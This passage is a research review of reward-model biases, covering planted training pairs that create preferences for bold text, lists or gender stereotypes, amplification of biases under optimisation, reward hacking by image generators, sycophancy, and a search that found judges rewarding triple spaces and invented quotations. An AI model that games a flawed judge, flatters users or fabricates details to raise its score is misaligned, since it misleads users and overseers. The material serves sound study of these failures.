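Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them further on new pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, keeping the original chosen answer as the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and sometimes mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

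| Feature | Change in the reward models' preference for it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

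Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. Training on vagueness, jargon and length together also reduced the preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure, and the preference for length from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped by about 0.9%.

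The repair shows that new data can weaken a bias, but it doesn't show that the original data caused it. The same repair would presumably work on a reward model whose preference for jargon came from its base model. Experiments that deliberately add a bias to the data, or vary the base model, are better suited to finding the source.

The slight rise in disagreement for lists and sycophancy, if it is real, occurred because the reward models' preference for these features was already no stronger than people's, and the new pairs weakened it further. In every added pair, the feature appears only in the rejected answer, so the models learn that lists are bad, when the aim was to teach them that a list does not make a worse answer better. Adding lists to chosen answers as often as to rejected ones would weaken the link between lists and being chosen without reversing it.

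## Training experiments that trace where a bias enters

A reward model's scores depend on its base model, preference data and training method, and two published reward models often differ in all three. Suppose a reward model built on base A with dataset X has a bias strength of 0.1 for lists, and another built on base B with dataset Y has one of 0.7. The difference could come from the bases, the datasets or both. Training two more reward models, A with Y and B with X, would separate the two influences. If their bias strengths were 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, switching from X to Y would add 0.4 on either base, and switching from A to B would add 0.2 with either dataset.

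Correlations within dataset Y cannot replace this experiment, because lists may win there for other reasons and base model B may already have favoured them. Retraining a finished reward model on edited pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, cannot replace it either.

Researchers can add an ingredient to a reward model's training to test whether it is enough to create a bias, or remove it to test whether the bias depends on it. Neither experiment proves that the same ingredient caused the bias in another reward model.

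### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference data alone can create a bias. They started with UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4's scores, kept the pairs with a clear gap in score, and deleted every pair that contained the formatting under test. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without the formatting. All the reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

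The researchers tested each reward model on 200 pairs that differed only in formatting.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500. With 200 test pairs, chance can move a win rate by about 7 points either way. The rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could therefore be due to chance, but the larger rises are far beyond that range. Zhang and colleagues measured a preference for emojis in existing judges but did not plant one. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis in 87% of pairs, and one open-weight reward model did so in only 15%.

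They also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback with its formatted answers left in and nothing planted. It preferred bold text in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%, so GPT-4's ordinary choices produced a bias at least as strong as the planted one. The imbalance behind the preference for bold text was slight. In a standard version of the dataset, bold text appeared in 3.2% of winning answers and 2.6% of losing ones. Deleting the formatted answers removed most or all of the bias. It also removed 57% of the pairs and lowered general accuracy, but the smaller dataset alone is unlikely to explain why the win rate for lists fell from 92.5% to 51.0%.

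After the researchers deleted formatted answers from the training data, the reward model still chose bold text in 57.5% of 200 pairs. They interpret this as a remaining bias. If they are right, it must come from the base model or from other features of the data. But the result is barely distinguishable from chance, and another reward model they trained after deleting formatted answers chose bold text 49.0% of the time.

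Besides deletion, the team trained a reward model with separate scores for quality and formatting, and penalised it when the quality score rose with the amount of bold text. This lowered the win rate of bold text from 89.0% to 54.5% with almost no loss of general accuracy.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis by Moya and colleagues, who traced a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature to two properties of its preference data. One is an average preference for the feature, and the other is a correlation between the feature and real quality. The planted pairs test only the average preference, because the two answers have the same content and the formatted one always wins. Even flawless raters could produce a biased judge through the correlation with quality.

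### What selection and training did with the planted preference

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to choose among answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct. With a reward model that had both planted preferences, choosing from 256 candidates per prompt instead of one raised the share of chosen answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no planted pairs, so the planted preferences account for only part of the increase.

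For the main training experiments, the team started from an earlier version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text. They trained it in three ways, each using the reward model that had both planted preferences. Offline direct preference optimisation labels one large batch of the model's answers and trains on it. The iterative version splits the same number of prompts into three batches and generates new answers after each round. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, scores new answers throughout training.

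| Training method | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline preference optimisation | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative preference optimisation | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Methods that kept generating new answers increased bold text far more than the offline method did. However, no run used a reward model trained without the planted pairs, so the comparison does not show how much those pairs contributed. Other developers had trained the same starting model iteratively against a reward model built from ordinary preference data, and their version used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Ordinary data can therefore lead to at least as much bold text as these planted pairs did, although that reward model also had more training data.

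### Planted gender preferences in text and pictures

A formatting bias is easy to plant because formatting is visible in every answer. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) planted a preference that depends on who the answer is about. A language model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Whenever the preferred recommendation went against the stereotype for the person's apparent gender, the researchers reversed the preference label with probability q.

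As q rose, ordinary reward models selected stereotyped answers more often, and language models trained on those answers made more stereotyped recommendations. This also happened with film recommendations, although the researchers had altered only the labels about jobs.

The same labels had little effect when the reward model instead added up weighted scores on written criteria. One criterion measured whether an answer treated people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited. This reward model therefore had little way to learn the stereotype, so the effect of biased labels depends partly on the judge's design.

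Cai and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for pictures, training two reward models from CLIP on the same 2.94 million pairs. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The first model was trained to score the man higher in every pair, and the second to score the woman higher. Before this training, CLIP scored men and women almost equally on average. Afterwards, the first model scored men 1.53 standard deviations above women, and the second scored them 0.74 below. A video generator that had shown men in 90% of its videos showed them in 98% after training with the first reward model and 65% after training with the second.

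Only the labels differed, so they must have caused the difference between the two reward models. But the planted pairs made up about 85% of the training data, so this experiment doesn't show what a small share of them would do. Also, 2.94 million is exactly the number of such pairs that the test pictures can form, so the researchers probably tested the reward models on pictures from their training data. The video results don't have this problem.

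A small share of planted training pairs can also bias image judges. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, found that planting about 2% of the training pairs made reward models built on CLIP and BLIP prefer the planted content in 88% to 100% of test pairs.

### A search through single words

The other possible source is the base model, which researchers can test by changing it while keeping the preference data the same. An earlier study had found a hint that the base model matters. Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

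This finding comes from a method called exhaustive token search. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model handles as one unit. The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to the question, and researchers rank the tokens by score. They don't have to guess in advance which words will score well, and they can't miss the highest-scoring one-token answer.

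Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used such rankings to measure values. They took psychologists' word lists for agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). Ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored nouns from these lists as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

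When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not simply favouring certain words whatever the question. Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and none for Gemma-based models.

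A second set of word lists gave less consistent results. Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. These differences did not reverse when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly more than a difference in values.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

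These ten reward models also differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language models they were built on. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each noun as an answer. The pattern appeared in the chat versions of both models and in the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text. Developers use preference data to make chat versions, so a pattern found only in those versions could have come from that data.

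The researchers also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the words that most distinguished the two models. The obvious measure, the difference in log-probability, gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever choose. They therefore weighted it by the average probability. If p is a word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama, then

word score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

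A word with a probability of 0.05 under Gemma and 0.40 under Llama has a score of 0.225 × 2.08, or about 0.47. A meaningless token whose probability goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a larger log difference, 6.9, but its score is almost zero. On this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

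For the controlled test, the team trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. The data was either 77,000 pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, they repeated the word search every 1,000 training steps. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at 9,578 steps.

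More data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference. A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after more than 100,000 pairs. Reward models from another team still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too.

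The experiment shows that the choice of base model can affect a reward model's scores, but not which part of pretraining is responsible, because the two base models differ in size, architecture and training text. The controlled runs also relied mainly on one question with one-word answers, whereas reward models usually score long answers. The earlier study found similar preferences in answers of several tokens, but nobody has shown that a Llama-based reward model would favour, for example, career advice that puts independence before family.

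### Which biases fit which source

About 500 pairs were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for bold text, while 77,000 could not remove a difference between "Freedom" and "Love". This is probably because the two texts in every planted pair differed only in formatting and the bold one was always preferred, whereas most ordinary pairs have nothing to do with freedom or love. If so, a few hundred pairs about such words might remove the difference, but neither team tried this.

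Formatting bias in reward models best fits the explanation that biases come from preference data. Adding examples in which the formatted answer won created the bias, and deleting formatted answers largely removed it. The dislike of refusals also fits, since Movva and colleagues reduced it by swapping labels. Image judges' preference for attractive faces fits as well, since *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* did not find the same pattern in CLIP.

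The difference between agency and communion fits the explanation that biases come from the base model. The penalty on visual detail may fit too, because CLIP already has it before any preference training. The preference for vague answers may also come from the base model, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found no obvious explanation for it in the training data, but nobody has tested this by changing the base model.

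Sycophancy may come from both the preference data and the model used as a judge. Preference data mildly rewards agreement, but judges given the same written principles also differ. Gaebler and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B rank answers using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. Gemma's rankings nonetheless rewarded it, Qwen's were close to neutral and those of GPT-OSS penalised it. Each model also wrote the answers and scored how sycophantic they were, so these differences can't be attributed to judging alone.

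Controlled experiments on how the base model affects bias appear to be confined to text. Xu and colleagues compared CLIP and BLIP as base models for ImageReward, but they reported accuracy, not bias. HPSv3 tends to favour beautiful pictures even when the prompt asks for ugly ones. Training reward models from CLIP and Qwen2-VL on the same preference data would show, for example, whether this tendency comes from HPSv3's base model or its preference data.

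## What happens when a model is optimised against a biased judge

Iterative preference optimisation produced far more bold text than the offline method, although both used the same reward model. The amount of a feature in the outputs therefore depends on the strength of the bias, how hard the developer optimises, and how often the policy produces the feature to begin with.

### The arithmetic of amplification

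If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a feature such as length is also normally distributed and correlates with the score at 0.3. The chosen output is then on average 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53, standard deviations above the mean in that feature. With 256 outputs, the highest score averages about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, which raises the shift in the feature only to about 0.85.

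Reinforcement learning can go much further. Developers usually restrain it with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the policy's outputs. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem. If π₀ is the starting model, the best possible policy is

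π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.05, an extra 0.1 points makes an answer e², or 7.4, times as likely relative to its rivals as it was before.

If each standard deviation of a normally distributed feature adds g points to the score, whatever else the output contains, the optimal policy raises the feature's average by g/β standard deviations. With g = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the shift is 2 standard deviations, so the average output has more of the feature than about 98% of the starting model's outputs.

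If that feature also correlates with the score at 0.3, the score has to rise by 2/0.3, or about 6.7, standard deviations. Best-of-N would need tens of billions of candidates to produce an increase that large. Even with a modest penalty, training can therefore reach outputs that the starting model would almost never produce.

For a feature that is either present or absent, such as bold text, a bonus of g multiplies the odds that it appears by e^(g/β). If g/β is 2, a feature in 40% of outputs rises to 83%, and one in 1% of outputs rises to 7%. A feature that the starting model never produces stays at zero.

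These calculations are idealised. The one for best-of-N is more reliable because every candidate comes from the starting model, but it fails if the scores are far from normally distributed, for example because a few padded answers score extremely high. The formula for training assumes that the algorithm finds the best possible policy, which real training doesn't reach. The value of g may also change during optimisation, because a judge's behaviour on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on outputs 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. Many features also have a maximum value, such as full saturation for colour.

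### Why quality can fall while the score rises

If quality and the judge's score are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting harder on the score never makes the outputs worse. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates raises quality by 0.89 standard deviations, and more candidates raise it further. The judge's bias only makes the gain smaller.

Experiments nonetheless found a reversal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the large model's score:

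best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly it erodes, so the best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The experiment treated the large model's score as the truth, so it measured only the smaller models' errors in imitating that score. A bias that human raters share would not have shown up as a decline.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models.

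Researchers have since found more features that policies exploit, such as the attractive faces that ReNO produced when it raised HPSv2.1's score. They have also begun to work out when optimisation increases a bias and when it reduces it.

### When preference training increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues give the most complete formal account for sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the error. Under the optimal policy, the rate of agreement changes by

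Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers. When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, this is roughly Cov(A, r)/β. Agreement then increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections do.

A judge that looks safe under light optimisation can do harm under heavy optimisation, because the highest scores then matter more than the averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 5%, which are unusually persuasive, score 3. Agreeing answers score only 0.15 on average. With β = 1, the average of e^(r/β) is 2.7 for corrections and 2.0 for agreeing answers, so training reduces sycophancy. Lowering β to 0.5, which strengthens the optimisation, raises these averages to 7.4 and 21.1, so training increases sycophancy.

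Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores back to the raters. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and data is unlimited, the reward model favours agreement exactly when this average is positive. The reward model can therefore favour corrections even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11.

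To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions with a user's mistake added, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different language model, so the sorting predicted the trend even for a model it wasn't based on. But they had instructed that other model to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ from those a model gives without such instructions.

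They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from each agreeing answer's score:

λ = β × log(average of e^(r/β) for agreeing answers / average of e^(r/β) for corrections)

If this is negative, λ is zero. In the example with β = 0.5, λ is 0.53. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training. It also needs a detector that can tell whether a response agrees with the user or corrects them, and someone has to know that the user is wrong.

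They conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompt, because those people tend to share any misconception in it. The three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed cannot be used to test this, because in all of them the rater had usually written the prompt.

Two studies from late 2026 question how much of deployed models' sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, generally caused the largest increase. Preference training added little or nothing, except in Tülu 3, where it added 7.2 percentage points on one test. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual measure, how often a model changes its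 answer when a user disagrees, mixes up how strongly the user's claim pushes the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Later training mostly changes the firmness.

Under the formula, preference training can either raise or lower sycophancy, so these results don't contradict it. The preference methods named in *Don't Blame The Preferences* learn from a fixed set of comparisons, like the offline method that had the smallest effect on bold text. Reinforcement learning against a reward model could still have a larger effect.

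### Image generators trained against three kinds of judge

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with one judge at a time and examined how its pictures changed. Besides HPS, they used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

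| Judge used in training | What improved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and aesthetic scores | Over-saturated colours, vivid backgrounds, misplaced or malformed objects |
| Grounding DINO | Object detection and prompt matching | Simple scenes centred on an object, less variety and realism |
| ORM | Prompt matching | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |

With HPS, the measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps. Every judge also let through structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

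Training with HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains. The detector partly offset HPS's neglect of objects, but the colours stayed over-saturated because the training still mostly followed HPS. The artefacts also remained, probably because neither judge penalises them.

To check this explanation, Hong and colleagues tested eight existing judges on 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with an artefact. HPS preferred the clean picture in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. ImageReward did best, at 68%, counting each tie as half a correct choice.

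The team's own detector, ArtifactReward, reached 80%. It consists of an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a carefully chosen question. The researchers started by asking whether the picture contained any unrealistic artefacts and collected the model's mistakes on a set of about 200 labelled pictures. A language model then reflected on the mistakes and rewrote the question, and the best versions went on to the next round. One final version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of the answer "no":

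artefact score = p(no) / (p(no) + p(yes))

Adding the detector's score to the training reward made pictures more realistic, as rated by GPT-4o, with every judge used in training. For the larger version of Janus-Pro, realism was 0.547 before training, 0.475 after training with HPS alone and 0.661 after training with HPS and the detector. Aesthetic scores mostly fell, as expected if they had been rewarding over-saturation.

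For the smaller version, however, GPT-4o rated realism higher after training with HPS alone (0.452) than before it (0.355), despite the artefacts. Apparently, a weak generator can gain more than it loses from training against a flawed judge. GPT-4o is itself an AI judge, so its realism scores need to be checked against human ratings. The detector also misses a fifth of such pairs, so a policy could learn to produce artefacts that the detector overlooks.

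### Tiny gaps in score

Image judges often give nearly the same score to several pictures made from one prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, showed how a common training algorithm, GRPO, enlarges those small differences. GRPO generates a group of pictures per prompt and turns each score into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that picture:

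advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A bias too small to matter on a leaderboard can change what a model learns over a whole training run. Suppose four pictures score 0.281, 0.280, 0.280 and 0.279. The standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 produce the same advantages. If the top picture in the first group won only because it was slightly more vivid, training rewards vividness as strongly as it would reward a large improvement in the second group.

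The team trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with two judges. HPSv2's scores kept rising, but the pictures became severely over-saturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 failed sooner, and its scores within a group were closer together, which fits the explanation.

Despite the damage, the pictures scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor after training with HPSv2 than before. But their score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 on a test of how well they followed their prompts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro marked.

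Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This raised the prompt-following result to 69.5, from 63.6 when training on UnifiedReward's scores. To find out how much of the gain came from the new judge, Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. That greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures but raised the prompt-following result only to 64.3, so most of the improvement in prompt-following came from the new judge.

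The control experiment shows that win rates help, though perhaps not for the reason given. Win rates based on scores also magnify tiny gaps, because a picture that scores 0.001 higher still wins. But they limit the reward for an outlier. In a group of eight, the best picture's advantage can reach about 2.6 under ordinary GRPO but only 1.5 when pictures are ranked by win rate. This limit may have slowed the drift.

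### Retraining on outputs that people pick

A model can also be optimised without a training algorithm that consults a judge. Midjourney shows its users four pictures and lets them enlarge a favourite, and a public dataset collects those favourites. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a series of models, each trained only on outputs that people picked from its predecessor's. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, up to a constant factor. After t rounds, the result is the same as that of KL-penalised training with β = 1/t.

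A feature that adds 0.1 points to the judge's score per standard deviation shifts by 2 standard deviations after 20 rounds, the same shift as in training with β = 0.05. With only four candidates per choice, a weak preference has three quarters of the effect, so that shift takes about 27 rounds. If the process continues, variety disappears and only the highest-scoring outputs remain. Mixing in real data in each round keeps the model closer to its starting point.

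This result depends on selection. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous ones' outputs without any selection. The traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Traits grew reliably only when the same model went through repeated rounds of preference optimisation, with its own recent answers always marked as better than the original model's. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented the growth. The preference experiments did not include sycophancy.

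The theory of Ferbach and colleagues also assumes that everyone has the same fixed taste. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved that variety can survive if selection alternates between different preferences. In an experiment with small pictures from ten classes, they measured variety by entropy, which is 0 when every picture belongs to one class and 2.30 when all ten are equally common. Entropy ended at 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equal ones and 1.69 with five. When one of two preferences was used for only 30% of the selections, entropy ended at 0.04, so the minority taste almost disappeared.

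Models may also learn from one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* tested two image generators, one whose simulated users liked warm colours and one whose users liked cool colours. Raising the share of user-selected pictures in the warm generator's training data from 50% to 60% brought it closer to its users' taste when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator. In a setting where more of the data came from the cool generator, the same increase moved it further from its users' taste, because many of the selected pictures reflected the other group's taste.

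People's tastes could change as well. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users gradually come to like whatever the model shows them. In their analysis, a kind of output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over completely, and users end up preferring it. Later raters would then approve of the bias, so human verdicts would no longer reveal it. Adding enough fixed reference data in each round makes the model and its users settle in the same place regardless of where they start. The size of the problem depends on how quickly real users' tastes drift, which is an empirical question.

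## Automated searches for biases nobody has listed

Optimisation amplifies whatever a judge rewards, including features that no researcher has thought to test. Most tests of judges start with a suspected bias, such as a preference for length, flattery or vivid colour. Movva and colleagues did not start with a suspected bias, but they looked for features in raters' choices, and a trained judge can have biases that those choices don't show. Wang and colleagues search the reward model directly, which only requires sending it text and reading the scores. They found that Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spaces between words.

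### Guessing, rewriting and selecting

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for help with unethical behaviour, and had language models turn each topic into a set of prompts. They searched each topic separately because biases can depend on the kind of prompt.

Six language models of different sizes answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then sees several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and guesses which features distinguish the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for biases, since it might then repeat well-known ones. They also reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst. This encourages the language model to look for faults in them. After merging similar guesses, the researchers start with 64 features.

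To test a guess, a language model adds the feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The feature is then measured by its bias strength and its win rate, which is the share of pairs in which a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature. A feature counts as a bias if its bias strength is positive and its win rate is below 0.5.

The search then keeps the features that do best on the two measures together. Suppose one feature has a bias strength of 0.9 and a win rate of 0.22, and another has 0.4 and 0.03. Neither is better than the other on both measures, so both are good candidates. A third feature with 0.3 and 0.30 is worse than either on both measures, so the search drops it first. A language model writes four variations on each of the 16 remaining features, and the next round compares the variations with the originals. After five rounds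 and about 320 features, ten features remain for each topic.

These rounds use only 16 or 32 prompts each and a single rewriting model, so some features pass by chance. The researchers therefore retest the remaining features on new prompts with three rewriting models. For each feature, both the reward model's preference for it and the referee's preference against it must be statistically significant. Significance is judged by the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the feature has no effect. A Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested, so with ten features, a p-value of 0.006 becomes 0.06 and fails the 0.05 threshold. Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and any feature that people would not object to.

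This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. They included ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and refusing to help with wrongdoing but then listing mistakes that get people caught.

The last test used a third set of prompts and required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models. For each candidate, the researchers took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it and multiplied it by 17. The result had to be below 0.01 for both the reward model and the referee, so the second-smallest p-value had to be below about 0.0003. Ten of the 17 candidates passed. Some of the other seven may also be real, because such a strict test misses weaker effects.

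### From typos to triple spaces

The triple-space bias came out of the topic on political events and figures, in four steps.

| Step | Feature | Bias strength | Referee's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces | +0.41 | 0.03 |

A chance typo in one of the sampled answers prompted the first guess. The reward model penalised both typos and doubled words, so neither was a bias. They probably stayed in the search because the referee marked them down so heavily. A search that kept only features the reward model already favoured would have dropped these guesses before reaching the one about spacing. The last step halved the strength of the bias but led the referee to mark the feature down in almost every case.

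None of the original answers contained triple spaces, so a language model could not have spotted the feature by reading them. Wang and colleagues also compared searches that spread 320 features over one, three or five rounds. The five-round search gave the best results, but its advantage is uncertain because they ran each search only once.

To test what the search misses, they planted preferences for three features, such as opening with "Sure", in a reward model's scores and added random noise. The first round of guesses often found a planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus for having that feature. This round did best when some of the sampled answers had the feature and others did not. The search can therefore easily miss rare features unless a later variation happens to reach them.

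### A reward for invented details

The search found a more worrying candidate bias on questions about plausible events that never happened. The feature was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one example, the original answer says it cannot provide information about a newspaper's corrections. The rewritten answer adds a denial from the newspaper's editor, whom the rewriting model invented.

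Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for specific, false details about the event that are not obviously wrong, and wrote their own description of it. Adding such details raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 2.52 points on average, about six times the effect of triple spaces. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap gives the version with invented details a 93% chance of winning, but the referee preferred that version in only 15.6% of pairs.

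Some of the original answers said little more than that they could not check the claim, so the reward model may partly have been rewarding any answer with more substance. The rewriting models were told to keep the length about the same and not to turn a refusal into an answer, which limits how much this could explain but does not rule it out. In either case, a policy trained on these scores could raise its reward by making things up.

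The search had described only one form of this bias, the unsourced quotation. The researchers therefore recommend reading the rewritten pairs as well as the descriptions, because a description can be too narrow or can refer to a feature that only occurs alongside the real cause.

### When the referee shares the bias

The referee, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a learned judge, so the search can miss biases it shares with the reward model. Suppose a feature raises the reward model's score by 1 point, and the referee prefers it in 70% of pairs but people prefer it in only 30%. Rewarding the feature is a bias, but the search discards it because the referee also prefers the feature.

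Shared biases are a realistic concern. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that both Skywork-V2-8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the same family as the referee, were highly susceptible to several. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had five versions of an AI judge compare stories by reasoning models, which generate reasoning before the story itself, with stories by other models. On average, each version chose the reasoning model's story in 87% to 99% of decisive comparisons, while people chose it in 58% of their votes. A reward model with the same strong preference would pass a check by any of these judges.

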